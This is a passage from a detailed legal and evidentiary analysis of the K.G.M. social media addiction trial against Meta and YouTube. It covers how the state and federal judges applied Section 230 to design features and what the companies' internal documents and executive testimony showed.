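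Meta also pointed out that K.G.M. had preferred Instagram to Facebook because she liked what she saw there. Kuhl agreed that why she started using Instagram might be relevant to causation, but there was also evidence about the features that affected her continued use. K.G.M. supported her case against Google with her testimony about autoplay and the psychiatrist Kara Bagot's opinion that YouTube's features could cause harms like hers. Clough reported that Kuhl had admitted most of the plaintiffs' experts in September despite an objection based partly on Section 230.

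The judge did not decide whether the features had injured K.G.M. To avoid a trial, the companies had to show that there was no real factual dispute, and a plaintiff's own testimony can be enough to create one. Such testimony is usually better evidence of whether she kept scrolling than of whether she would have stopped if the feed had been built differently.

Snap, then still a defendant, raised a newer objection based on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about a California law that restricted showing like counts to minors. The Ninth Circuit held that the law regulated the content of a platform's speech and that the state had less restrictive ways to protect children's mental health. Kuhl answered that the plaintiffs based liability on notifications that allegedly manipulated how much time they spent in the app, not on the display of like counts, which they were not trying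 to ban.

That answer avoids a conflict with the Ninth Circuit but narrows the case about likes. A company could be liable for the alert that brought K.G.M. back to check the likes on her photo, but not for displaying the count. In the same order, Kuhl reaffirmed that companies could be liable for rewards that keep users checking. She did not explain how to distinguish such a reward from a displayed like count, which may itself be the reward for a girl waiting for it to rise.

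### What the jurors were told about content

At trial, the lawyers mostly avoided discussing what K.G.M. had watched. MLex describes a dispute over whether Meta could tell the jury about certain tools without opening the subject of content. Schmidt wanted to tell the jury only that the tools existed. Josh Autry, one of K.G.M.'s lawyers, said that if the companies brought in any evidence about content, his side would attack them over the content they had failed to police. "It doesn't matter if you crack a window or kick it down," he told Kuhl. She worried that evidence about the companies' content practices could confuse the jury, particularly if the trial went on to punitive damages.

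The instruction that Calvert quotes ruled out liability for showing or recommending third-party content. PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* describes the instruction more broadly, as an order to disregard what the posts and videos contained. The quoted wording is the better guide, and it didn't require jurors to assume that posts had no effect on K.G.M. In November, Kuhl had written that Meta "certainly may argue to the jury" that content caused K.G.M.'s injuries.

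Jurors could therefore treat an upsetting video as an alternative explanation for the plaintiff's distress, but not as a reason to find Meta or YouTube negligent. That distinction is difficult to apply to several years of a child's life, but Judge Kuhl thought the jury had received enough guidance. She cited the repeated instructions in June 2026 when she again rejected the companies' Section 230 defense, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

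### A federal judge draws the line elsewhere

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presides over the federal cases in Oakland, started from the same statute and also relied on *Lemmon*, but she reached nearly the opposite result on the features that mattered most to K.G.M. Her order in the Northern District of California's *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2024) concerned consumer-protection claims that more than 30 states brought against Meta. In it she followed her November 2023 ruling on young users' injury claims.

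| Feature or claim | Kuhl, state court | Gonzalez Rogers, federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Can support a claim | Protected |
| Notifications | Can support a claim | Protected when they alert users to third-party content |
| Display of like counts | Plaintiffs did not base liability on it | Protected |
| Recommending posts | Protected | Protected |
| Disappearing content | Protected | Protected |
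| Appearance-altering filters | Can support a claim | Can support a claim |
| Multiple accounts | Can support a claim | Not necessarily protected |
| Failure to warn | Can go ahead | Can go ahead for now |

Gonzalez Rogers and Kuhl disagree mainly about the remedy. Gonzalez Rogers asked what Meta would have to change, and concluded that fixing infinite scroll "would necessarily require defendants to publish less third-party content", so she treated the claim as one about publishing. Kuhl considered the same consequence when she discussed the First Amendment, but thought the companies could be liable for addictive features "even if less content is delivered as a result".

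Kuhl and Gonzalez Rogers also drew different conclusions from the idea that a feature works regardless of content. Kuhl took it as a sign that a claim was about design. When the states made a similar argument about Meta's algorithms, Gonzalez Rogers replied that it only confirmed the algorithms were "content-neutral", which under Ninth Circuit precedent is a reason to protect them. She reasoned the same way about the number of likes shown on a post, comparing it to Yelp's star ratings, which add up what users have submitted.

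Claims about filters survived in both courts because filters can harm users who publish nothing. Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge, accepted that a child could suffer from making and seeing an altered picture of herself, even if she never posted it. She was also more willing than Kuhl to allow a claim about poor tools for reporting child sexual abuse images, so she did not favor the companies on every point.

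Gonzalez Rogers declined to dismiss failure-to-warn claims about known risks of addiction from "any platform features", including features that were otherwise protected, though she noted her skepticism and called the law unsettled. Neither judge's rulings bind the other, but under Gonzalez Rogers's approach, K.G.M.'s failure-to-warn claim might have reached a jury largely intact, while K.G.M.'s design claim against Instagram would have lost infinite scroll, autoplay and most notifications. The design claim against YouTube, which never included filters, would have had very little left.

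### How well the distinction holds up

Techdirt founder Mike Masnick made the argument about an Instagram full of drying paint. Used as a legal defense, it is the but-for argument that Kuhl rejected in 2023.

Masnick's example changes the content and leaves the features alone, so it doesn't test how much time the features add. Suppose a girl would spend no time on videos of drying paint, however the app presented them. She would spend one hour a day on posts she likes if the app showed them in pages without alerts, and three hours if it showed her the same posts in an endless feed with alerts. The features would account for the additional two hours, because the posts are the same.

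Eric Goldman's objection, in *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, is harder to answer. He argues that social media services consist of third-party content, and that configuring them is an editorial decision about how to present that content. The line between design and publishing therefore "seems illusory" to him. He also thinks Gonzalez Rogers didn't protect the companies enough. In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024), he wrote that he "vigorously" disagreed with both judges' 2023 rulings. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, whom Calvert quotes, says that all media try to hold an audience, as novels and television series do with cliffhangers.

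Kuhl's reasoning gives a partial answer. A cliffhanger is part of the story, while autoplay starts the next video however the last one ended. But newspapers and broadcasters also make choices about presentation that have little to do with any one story, such as how many pages to print or how soon the next program starts. Kuhl noted in 2023 that the companies had cited no case in which someone sued a publisher over how it provided content, as opposed to the content itself. The lack of such a case shows that the question was new, but the companies could still have been right.

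Other lawyers support some distinction, though not always Kuhl's. In McGraw Hill's *Meta, Google Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), Gregory Dickinson says courts are increasingly trying to separate "platform functionality or platform conduct" from third-party speech, though he describes the trend more than he defends it. The federal judges Kuhl cited in July 2024 would go further than she could, because they doubt that recommending a post counts as publishing it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and so fell outside Section 230. That theory helps plaintiffs get past the statute but gives the company a better First Amendment defense.

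Goldman's objection is strongest for the endless feed and weakest for filters and late-night alerts. A company could stop sending notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. without changing which posts the app holds or the order it shows them in. Ending the feed, however, would require the company to decide how many posts to show and which one comes last. The line between design and content is not entirely illusory, but it blurs where a feature works by supplying more posts.

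Kuhl's orders don't settle whether a platform can be liable when a design feature harms a user by showing her more third-party content. Suppose a girl sees 200 makeup videos in an evening instead of 20 because the feed never ends, and the videos make her hate her face. Her distress comes from third-party content, but she would have seen far less of it in a feed that stopped. Kuhl wrote that the content doesn't rule out liability for harm from the scroll "itself", without saying whether that includes the effect of the additional 180 videos. If it does, a plaintiff can recover for the effects of posts based on how many she saw rather than what they showed. If it doesn't, the jury has to separate the harm of scrolling from the harm of the videos, and the instruction quoted by Calvert doesn't explain how.

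Recommendation makes design even harder to separate from content, because an endless feed depends on a system that keeps finding posts to put in it. The jurors could blame Instagram for making the feed endless, but not for recommending the posts that filled it. Their verdict doesn't show whether they kept the two apart, and an appeals court will have to decide whether jurors can be required to make that distinction.

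## Meta's internal documents and its executives' answers

Kuhl's rulings settled which features jurors could blame Meta for. Whether the company had been careless in building them depended largely on what it knew, which Lanier tried to prove with emails, presentations and studies by Meta's staff. He questioned Adam Mosseri on February 11 and Mark Zuckerberg on February 18. Two former employees, Brian Boland and Arturo Béjar, also testified about how the company had handled internal warnings.

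The exhibits came from a much larger collection. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* that courts had recently unsealed thousands of pages of Meta's internal material. Some of the most quoted lines come from the federal cases in Oakland. In Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), for example, lawyers for school districts quote a Meta document that reads "Teens are hooked despite how it makes them feel" and another titled or captioned "The Young Ones are the Best Ones." Neither line appears in Luciano-Adams's detailed account of Zuckerberg's testimony or in the Daily Journal's, so this report does not assume that the Los Angeles jurors saw them.

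Courtroom reporters usually recorded only a sentence or two of each exhibit and often left out who wrote it. The same sentence would prove different things about the company if it came from a vice president rather than a market analyst.

### Children under 13

Zuckerberg had told Congress that children under 13 were not allowed on Instagram. Lanier confronted him with estimates from 2015, around the time K.G.M. joined at 9. One was that Instagram had more than 4 million users under 13, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Another was that 30% of Americans aged 10 to 12 used the app, according to WYSU's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), an NPR story. The two figures roughly agree, since the United States had about 12 million children of those ages.

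Zuckerberg answered that a "potentially meaningful number of people" lie about their age (ABA Journal, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg testifies in first social media addiction trial*, 2026). He said that the age limit was very difficult to enforce and that Meta had developed ways to find and remove underage users. He also regretted not having worked out sooner how to identify them (Bansal, *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*, 2026). Lanier replied that Meta did not have those measures in place when K.G.M. joined.

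The estimates are consistent with the claim that Instagram's rules forbade young children, but they show that Meta knew the rule was failing on a large scale. They were relevant to the failure-to-warn claim, which covered foreseeable use by minors, because Meta could hardly call children's use of the app unforeseeable after estimating that 4 million of them were on it. Under Kuhl's rulings, though, Meta could not be held liable solely for failing to verify ages.

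Lanier also argued that Meta had wanted these children. WYSU reports that one document included a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old. If the report is accurate, the goal is more damaging than the estimates, because a company can know about underage users without trying to keep them online. But the report summarizes the goal in one sentence without quoting it or saying who wrote it, so it is hard to tell whether a team ever worked toward it.

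Later documents concern teenagers and "tweens", children just short of their teens. In more than one email exchange, employees noted that Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for 2017. In a chat, one employee asked, "Oh good, we're going after under-13-year-olds now?" A colleague answered that "Zuck" had been talking about it for a while, and another called it "gross". The press reports don't date the chat or name the employees. A 2018 presentation included the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", which most news reports repeated.

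Zuckerberg said Lanier was mischaracterizing him. Meta had discussed services that children could use safely, including an Instagram for under-13s that it never launched, according to Marianas Variety's *Meta's Zuckerberg denies at LA trial that Instagram targets kids*. Zuckerberg suggested that the 2018 presentation might refer to such plans, and Meta's lawyers gave the same explanation for the chat.

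That is plausible, since an employee could easily describe a planned children's app as "going after" children. It is less reassuring beside another email that K.G.M.'s lawyers presented. *Meta Knew About Addiction Issues and Misled Parents, Whistleblowers Testify in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that top executives lamented the loss of teenagers in that email but saw "a shot at getting kids" through dedicated apps and then moving them to Facebook and Instagram. A separate app for children could have been both a safer product and a way to recruit future Instagram users.

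The 2018 presentation also included figures on retention, the share of new users who are still active after a given period. Luciano-Adams reports that people who had joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of people who had joined at 20.

News reports disagree about this finding. WYSU dates the document to 2020 and compares 11-year-olds with older users of Meta's apps. Michigan Public, in its story on the verdict, reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. The comparison between age groups is better supported, because two reports from the day of the testimony agree on it and Lanier asked Zuckerberg about "people who join Facebook at 11 years old". The figure is therefore not evidence of whether Instagram held children's attention better than its rivals did.

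The figure doesn't measure addiction either. Most Americans who wanted a Facebook account had probably opened one well before they turned 20, so those who first joined at that age may have been less interested from the start. An 11-year-old who gets around an age limit is probably keener than most, and many of her friends will soon join. Still, someone at Meta had calculated that children below the minimum age became long-term users and had drawn a commercial lesson from it.

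The 2018 presentation is evidence of what some Meta employees wanted from children K.G.M.'s age while she was using Instagram. It can't explain why she joined if she did so at 9, because she would already have been using the app for about three years.

Zuckerberg also argued that Meta had no strategy of pursuing young users because teenagers bring in less than 1% of its advertising revenue. That weakens the idea that the company needed immediate revenue from them. But the retention figures still suggest a reason to want them, because a child who stays for decades spends most of that time as an adult whom advertisers will pay to reach.

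### Goals for time spent

Zuckerberg had also told Congress in 2024 that he did not give his Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend". Lanier showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. K.G.M. was about 10 at the time, and Lanier asked Zuckerberg whether he had been trying to increase time spent while she was on the app.

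Zuckerberg agreed that Meta once had such goals. He said he had decided against them "at some point" and told his teams to focus on utility and value instead. The documents cover a long period, and what each one can prove about K.G.M. depends partly on her age when it was written.

| What Lanier showed | Period | K.G.M.'s approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's goal of 12% more time spent | 2016 | 10 |
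| Most of the other documents focused on time spent | 2017–2018 | 11 to 13 |
| Mosseri's performance review | 2022 | 16 |
| "Milestones" for daily Instagram use, rising from 40 to 46 minutes per user | 2023–2026 | 17 to 20 |

The older documents are the most useful for judging negligence because they date from the years when K.G.M. was a child forming her habits. Most of the milestones fall after July 2023, when she sued, so they can't explain her childhood use. They mattered more for whether the jurors believed Zuckerberg.

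His statement to Congress was in the present tense, so it could have been accurate if Meta had dropped the goals before 2024. Mosseri's 2022 review makes this harder to accept. He wrote that his primary goal was to keep Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens." Time was a measure of success rather than the stated goal, but a manager judged by time spent has much the same reason to increase it.

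The milestones are more ambiguous. Daily Journal describes them as projections, and a company can forecast more use of its app without ordering anyone to bring it about. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable, and one of the few ways to compare Meta's progress with its competitors'. The six extra minutes, a 15% increase over three years, are an average for users in general, so they don't show a plan to keep children in particular online.

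Lanier's best challenge was to the use of engagement as a proxy for value. Zuckerberg said he assumed that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more." Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because it was addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*, go straight from that answer to his remark that the idea did not apply here, but Daily Journal's fuller quotation has him first admitting that "that can be true".

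The admission is important because Meta can't tell from minutes alone whether people value the time they spend or use the app compulsively. A girl whose daily use rises from 40 minutes to an hour may have found a group of friends who share her hobby, or she may keep trying to stop and failing. To tell which, Meta would need another measure, such as asking users whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

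Lanier also showed internal messages in which insiders described Meta's algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way." Zuckerberg disagreed with that description. The messages are harsher than the 2023 group chat about viewport views and sessions, but similar in substance. The quoted phrase is better evidence of an employee's opinion of the system than of how engineers had configured it, because the writer's job and the rest of the conversation are not available.

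Eric Goldman told Bansal that Meta had undisputedly sought engagement. He thought K.G.M. also had to show that Meta had intentionally addicted its users and harmed her by doing so, both in ways the law recognizes. Goldman is right that a desire for engagement doesn't establish harm, since novelists and football leagues want people's attention too. But he set the standard for Meta's conduct too high, because negligence doesn't require intent. The jurors could find Meta negligent if it had tried to get users to spend more time on its platforms without reasonable care for how that would affect children.

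Some exhibits concerned how Zuckerberg came across in public. Communications staff had advised him to seem "authentic, direct, human" and not "robotic" or "corporate", and a 2017 document contained advice to sound more sympathetic when he talked about child safety. He said his staff were "just giving feedback" and that he was well known to be bad at public speaking, which made people in the courtroom laugh. Most large companies coach their chief executives, and the advice had no bearing on how Instagram worked, though it may have made jurors warier of his manner.

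### The "like a drug" chat

In his opening statement, Lanier highlighted a conversation in which a Meta employee called Instagram "like a drug" and described the staff as "basically pushers". He compared the company to tobacco firms and cited other employees who worried that Meta was doing too little about possible harm to children. Huamani and Ortutay, who reported the opening, don't date the conversation or name the employee.

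In the federal case, the school districts' lawyers quote what appears to be the same chat and attribute it to Meta researchers. Lieff Cabraser's brief quotes it as "IG is a drug… We're basically pushers." The brief omits the text between the two sentences, which might have shown whether the researchers were joking, alarmed or both. An opening statement isn't evidence, and the press accounts of Mosseri's and Zuckerberg's testimony don't mention either man addressing the chat.

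If the writers were researchers, their remark is stronger evidence than an accountant's would be, because studying users was their job. The remark supports the argument that Meta should have known of a danger, since people inside the company had thought of one and could have looked into it further. It doesn't show that anyone with authority over Instagram's design read the message, or prove that Instagram harmed anybody. A researcher may be wrong, and the quoted words contain no data on who became dependent, how often, or through which feature. Even a researcher who was right about many teenagers could not have known whether the remark was true of K.G.M.

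After lunch on the day Zuckerberg testified, Lanier showed him a document on "youth empathy" that referred to "known negative effects" of more screen time, including disrupted sleep and long-term effects on cognition. Unlike a remark in a chat, this looks like a conclusion that someone wrote up for colleagues. But screen time covers far more than Instagram, and the writer could have misunderstood the research when calling these effects "known".

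Zuckerberg maintained that existing science had not shown that social media causes worse mental health, and cited a National Academy of Sciences report. If correct, that is a good answer to the claim that Meta knew its app harmed children. It answers the *Verdict Form* less completely, because the form also covered a danger that was only "likely" and that Meta "should" have known about. A reasonable company sometimes has to act on a risk before scientists have proved the harm.

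### Mosseri on addiction and problematic use

Mosseri testified that he didn't believe people could be clinically addicted to social media. He distinguished clinical addiction from what he and his colleagues call problematic use, which he defined as people spending "more time on Instagram than they feel good about". He said this "definitely happens".

Lanier then quoted a podcast interview from a few years earlier in which Mosseri had said the opposite about addiction. Mosseri replied that he had probably used the word "too casually", as people often do. He did not claim to be a medical expert, but said that someone very close to him had suffered from serious clinical addiction, which had made him careful with the term (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*).

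The podcast remark suggests that Mosseri had recognized for years that some people find Instagram hard to put down. It shows little about whether he believed they were addicted in a medical sense, because many people say they are addicted to coffee or a television series without meaning that they need treatment.

Béjar testified that when he returned to the company in 2019, a researcher on the well-being team told him that staff had studied addiction but could no longer talk about it. Béjar said they had renamed it "problematic use" and defined it as extreme behavior. He came away feeling that addiction was "a dirty word". Part of his account was secondhand, and Meta may have had a sound reason to avoid a medical term for something its researchers had not diagnosed.

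The definitions that Mosseri and Béjar described would give very different totals, because very many people spend more time on an app than they feel good about, while few show extreme behavior. The 2019 Facebook study that Lembke cited used a third definition, stricter than Mosseri's. A company could therefore report a high or a low rate of problematic use among the same users, depending on which definition it chose.

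If people were having a bad experience, Zuckerberg asked the jury, "why would they keep using the product?" By Mosseri's own definition, people with problematic use do exactly that. Zuckerberg came close to acknowledging this when he said it would be bad for Meta in the long term if people used its apps more than they wanted to. He may be right about the company's interests over ten years, but an unhappy child can lose a lot of sleep before leaving the app.

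None of the questions on the verdict form mentioned addiction, so the jurors did not have to choose between "clinical addiction" and "problematic use." They could accept everything Mosseri said about clinical addiction and still decide that problematic use was a danger to minors, or they could decide that an hour of use a teenager regrets is not an injury.

### Project Myst

Project Myst, short for the Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends Survey, was a study by Meta and the University of Chicago. The researchers asked 1,000 teenagers and their parents about the teenagers' social media use. In his opening, Lanier told the jury the study had found that children who had gone through "adverse events" such as trauma and stress were especially vulnerable to addiction, and that supervision by parents made little difference.

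The passages quoted in The American Bazaar are more cautiously worded than Lanier's summary. According to them, family and household factors had "little association with teens' reported levels of attentiveness to their social media use", and neither the parents' nor the teenagers' reports of supervision were associated with the teenagers' "attentiveness or capability". Attentiveness presumably means how consciously a teenager uses the apps, and capability how well she can control her use, rather than hours of use or a diagnosis.

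When Lanier asked about the study, Mosseri remembered nothing specific beyond its name, although a document seemed to show that he had approved it. "We do a lot of research projects," he said. He acknowledged that Meta had not published the findings or issued any warning to teenagers or parents because of them. Meta's lawyers argued that the survey had measured whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted.

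The lawyers' narrower reading fits the quoted wording better. It also means that Meta was collecting information that data on time spent can't provide. Researchers studying overuse can reasonably ask teenagers whether they feel unable to control their use, even if some misjudge themselves.

The finding on trauma is an association. Teenagers who reported more stressful events also tended to report more trouble moderating their use. Stress may lead a child to use an app as an escape. Heavy use may also cause some of the stress, for instance through arguments with parents or poor grades, and depression could contribute to both. A survey that questions each family once can't separate these possibilities. Researchers can learn more by following the same children over several years. Those in a Manchester study did this, and Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* explains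 that they examined what happened when a child used social media more than that child usually did. An experiment, such as Meta's own tests of deactivation and hidden likes, can go further because the researchers make the change themselves.

The finding on supervision has a different weakness. In a random sample of 1,000 teenagers, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.06 in either direction (1 is a perfect correlation). The sample was large enough to detect all but a weak link between supervision and self-control, if it was representative and the questions measured both well.

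But supervision can work without producing an association. Suppose 500 of the teenagers are prone to overuse, and 40% of them would struggle if left alone. Their parents notice and supervise them closely, which lowers the figure to 20%. The other 500 teenagers are unsupervised because they don't need it, and 20% of them struggle anyway. The survey would find the same rate in supervised and unsupervised homes, even though supervision had helped 100 teenagers.

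Each side could use both findings. Lanier cited the finding on supervision to argue that Meta shouldn't blame parents. But if that finding is true, a warning that only led parents to supervise more closely might have achieved little, which weakens the link between a missing warning and K.G.M.'s injuries. Her mother's testimony that she would have withheld the phone altogether partly avoids this problem, because withholding a phone is different from supervising its use.

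The finding on trauma supported Meta's argument that K.G.M.'s troubles began in her childhood, but it also made that argument riskier. If Meta had learned that children with painful lives had more trouble controlling their social media use, a reasonable company might have taken more care with them. How far this applies to K.G.M. depends on when Meta received the results, and the press accounts don't give that date.

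### The decision on beauty filters

Zuckerberg's decision on filters is the clearest example jurors heard of a senior executive making a choice after a specific warning. By his account, Meta temporarily banned certain cosmetic filters after outsiders raised concerns about girls. It then let people create and use such filters but declined to recommend them. K.G.M. was 13 or 14 when the ban began in October 2019.

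Lanier questioned him about a study that Meta had commissioned from the University of Chicago. Luciano-Adams writes that it suggested beauty filters harm teenage girls' mental health. WYSU reports instead that experts hired by the company affirmed that filters contributed to body-image problems. Expert opinion is good evidence that Meta had been warned, but to show that filters cause harm, researchers would need to compare girls who use them with similar girls who don't.

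Zuckerberg had called removing the filters "paternalistic". On the stand he said it would have been "going too far to tell people they couldn't make them" and that the compromise was quite reasonable. He added that Meta itself had never made filters that imitated cosmetic surgery. Lanier also questioned Mosseri at length about filters, and Mosseri said the company tried to be "as safe as possible but also censor as little as possible."

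News reports differ on how much Meta brought back. Daily Journal reports that Lanier asked about filters that could mimic the effects of plastic surgery, and that Meta ended up allowing users to create them. Luciano-Adams writes that Meta kept a ban on filters that imitate or promote cosmetic surgery but lifted a broader ban on changes that makeup could not reproduce. If Luciano-Adams is right, the final policy was stricter than Lanier's questions implied. Meta shut down all filters made by outsiders in January 2025, after K.G.M.'s childhood had ended.

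Free expression is a serious reason not to ban photo filters, and most adults would object if a company decided how they could edit their own faces. That reason is weaker for a 13-year-old. Meta could have kept the filters for adults and withheld them from minors, though some minors would have got around the rule by lying about their age, which was already a problem for Meta. When Meta doesn't recommend a filter, fewer people come across it by chance, but this does little to protect a girl who is already looking for one.

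This evidence was also relevant to punitive damages, which depended on the involvement of someone in charge. The "like a drug" chat was not linked to anyone in that position, but Zuckerberg defended the decision on filters as his own. The jurors still had to judge whether he had consciously disregarded children's safety or had made a bad decision after weighing real concerns about safety and freedom.

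### Former employees on the company's priorities

Boland, who helped build Facebook's advertising business and left in 2020 after 11 years, testified the day after Zuckerberg. He said Meta had a strategy to go after teenagers, driven by competition from apps such as TikTok, and that managers ignored safety concerns they had a chance to act on. By the time he left, he had come to believe that competition, power and growth mattered most to Zuckerberg.

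Boland's most useful testimony was about age. Zuckerberg had described how hard it is to catch children who lie, but Boland said that Meta's data on age and gender was the best in the industry. The company could predict users' ages from their behavior on its platforms as well as the birthdays they entered. Advertisers can tolerate predictions that are often a year or two off, but a company that uses them to delete accounts will remove some 14-year-olds by mistake. Boland's testimony shows that Meta had more evidence of users' ages than the birthdays they entered, but not how accurately it could have identified a 9-year-old.

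Béjar, who led safety engineering at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and advised Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, testified on March 5. He said Zuckerberg gave him strong support and the resources to fix problems during his first period at the company, but that Zuckerberg and Mosseri ignored him during the second when he brought them data on harm to young users. "Today, they are really misleading parents about how safe Instagram is," he told the jury.

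He also told the jury that the features reinforce one another and that friends give children another reason to return, because a child who comes back to see what they are doing is soon scrolling again. Béjar said people at Meta knew the features contributed to problematic use, but that attempts to change them didn't last because the company put usage first.

Part of his evidence came from a 2021 survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users that he had helped oversee. K.G.M.'s lawyers used its results on bullying to argue that executives knew of rising harm. Users, not Meta, write bullying messages, so under Kuhl's instruction the jury could not hold Meta liable for the messages themselves. The survey is more relevant to how Meta responded to bad news from its own researchers.

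Mosseri had testified that Instagram moved nine employees to its well-being team in 2019. Béjar called the team "tragically understaffed" and said managers often moved its members to other work. Meta's lawyers pointed out that he had averaged only three hours a week as a consultant and argued that he knew little about the company's safety work after 2015. These points weaken his claims about Meta's overall effort, and especially about Instagram's safety in 2026. They matter less to his account of what he had told Zuckerberg and Mosseri, which doesn't depend on how many hours he worked.

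Under cross-examination, Boland and Béjar, both sharp critics of Meta, said they did not think the company had intentionally designed its apps to hurt teenagers. Their testimony did not undermine K.G.M.'s main claims, because neither negligence nor malice, as California defines it, requires an intent to hurt anyone.

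## YouTube's internal documents and its claim not to be social media

The heads of Meta and Instagram testified, but YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, did not, Butler Eagle reported. Most of the reported evidence about YouTube's aims came from a few internal documents and from Cristos Goodrow, the engineering vice president who built its recommendation algorithm. He testified on February 23 and 24.

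Rachel Lanier gave the fullest public list of the documents in her Senate testimony, where she says the exhibits she cites were admitted at trial. She was K.G.M.'s lawyer and was arguing for new laws, so she had little reason to include slides that helped YouTube. Tan and Kang, who covered Mark Lanier's opening statement, describe another document, a presentation comparing YouTube to a babysitter.

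| Document | Date | Author or setting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with the phrase "viewer addiction" | June 7, 2012 | Unnamed employee, notes from an app review | A "Creator App" for Apple devices |
| Slides on a billion hours a day | March 18, 2013 | Staff meeting about viewers | YouTube |
| "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention" | 2015 | Tristan Harris, design ethicist | Google products in general |
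| "Deep dive" with the word "Addictive" | February 4, 2016 | YouTube's main app team | YouTube's main app |
| Chart of target ages | August 21, 2019 | YouTube Kids strategy meeting | YouTube Kids and YouTube |
| Babysitter presentation | Not reported | Not reported | YouTube |

The line about winning teenagers by bringing them in as tweens comes from Meta's 2018 presentation. *The Kaley G. M. Social Media Trial* (Szczepanski, 2026), a law firm's podcast, misattributes it to a YouTube strategy memo.

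### "Viewer addiction"

In a 2012 email, an employee wrote that the "goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction." In a 2025 deposition, lawyers asked John Harding, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, about the line. He said he was unsure whether it meant YouTube intended to make the app addictive, according to Newswav.

The email shows that at least one employee treated addiction as a goal. It is weak evidence of company policy, because no account names the writer or explains what the app's designers did with the email. The app's name also suggests that it was for people who make videos, not for children like K.G.M., who was 6 at the time and had just begun watching them.

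The 2016 presentation is better evidence for K.G.M. It came from the team responsible for YouTube's main app, when she was about 10, and included the line "We aspire to be an app that is…Addictive." People who make games and apps often use that word as praise, but the team also wrote that the app "should compel users to come back more and more often", which describes a pattern of behavior and not just how much people enjoy a video.

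The slide doesn't mention children, and Rachel Lanier doesn't say whether any executive approved it or which features the team changed as a result. Goodrow maintained that YouTube was built to provide quality entertainment, not to be addictive, according to ABA Journal's *YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*.

### A billion hours a day

In 2012, when people were watching 175 million hours of YouTube video a day, the company set a goal of a billion hours a day by 2016. It called this a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal", a management term for a very ambitious long-term target. Reaching it would take growth of about 55% a year for four years (175 million × 1.55⁴ ≈ 1.01 billion), near the top of the 45% to 56% range in the 2013 slides.

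The billion-hour target alone doesn't prove that YouTube wanted longer sessions. Total watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the average time each watches, so YouTube could also have raised it by adding viewers. With three times as many viewers, each would have needed to watch about 1.9 times as long to meet the target, and with almost six times as many, nobody would have needed to watch any longer. The slide on autoplay, queueing and resume from the same presentation is stronger evidence, because it lists longer visits as an aim in its own right.

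When Lanier pressed him on the target, Goodrow answered that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time" but to give people "the most value", according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). Watch time is a better measure of value than clicks in one respect, because a misleading title can get people to click on a bad video but can't keep them watching for long. However, watch time has the same weakness as Zuckerberg's proxy, because compulsive viewing also raises the total.

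Lanier also told the jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. That gave him a financial interest in people watching more, but most senior technology executives have the same interest, and it doesn't show that his account of the software was wrong.

### Goodrow on scrolling and recommendations

Goodrow testified that YouTube would consider relentless scrolling a failure. He said the company wanted people to get to the videos they were looking for "as quickly as possible every time." If they have to scroll, he said, they get frustrated, and the recommendation software isn't doing its job well. Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial; youth ad-revenue study probed*, reported that on his second day Goodrow told the jury the software was designed to limit endless scrolling.

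That is convincing for YouTube's home page, where people scroll to find something to watch, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how long they then watch. Suppose a boy scrolls for 10 minutes and watches for 20. After the recommendations improve, he scrolls for one minute and watches for an hour. He scrolls far less, as Goodrow intended, but his visit has grown from 30 minutes to 61.

Goodrow's explanation fits Shorts least well. Scrolling on the home page delays the next video, but swiping in Shorts brings it up, so someone who swipes constantly may be using the feed as YouTube designed it to be used.

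Lanier had Goodrow go through the features YouTube had added over the years, including recommendations, autoplay for videos and ads, and a version for children. Lanier argued that they put users on a "treadmill of continuous checking" for new videos. Goodrow replied, "We don't want anybody to be addicted to anything." Lanier's phrase is a reasonable description of notifications about new uploads, but it fits autoplay less well because the next video starts without the viewer checking for it.

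The jurors also saw YouTube documents that cited outside research on the harmful effects of watching too much video. Goodrow agreed that children shouldn't lose sleep because of YouTube and said that the company had created viewing timers and break reminders for that reason. His answer showed that YouTube had tried to reduce a risk, which helped its defense, but it also supported K.G.M.'s failure-to-warn claim by showing that the company had recognized the risk. She needed to prove only that YouTube should have known of the danger.

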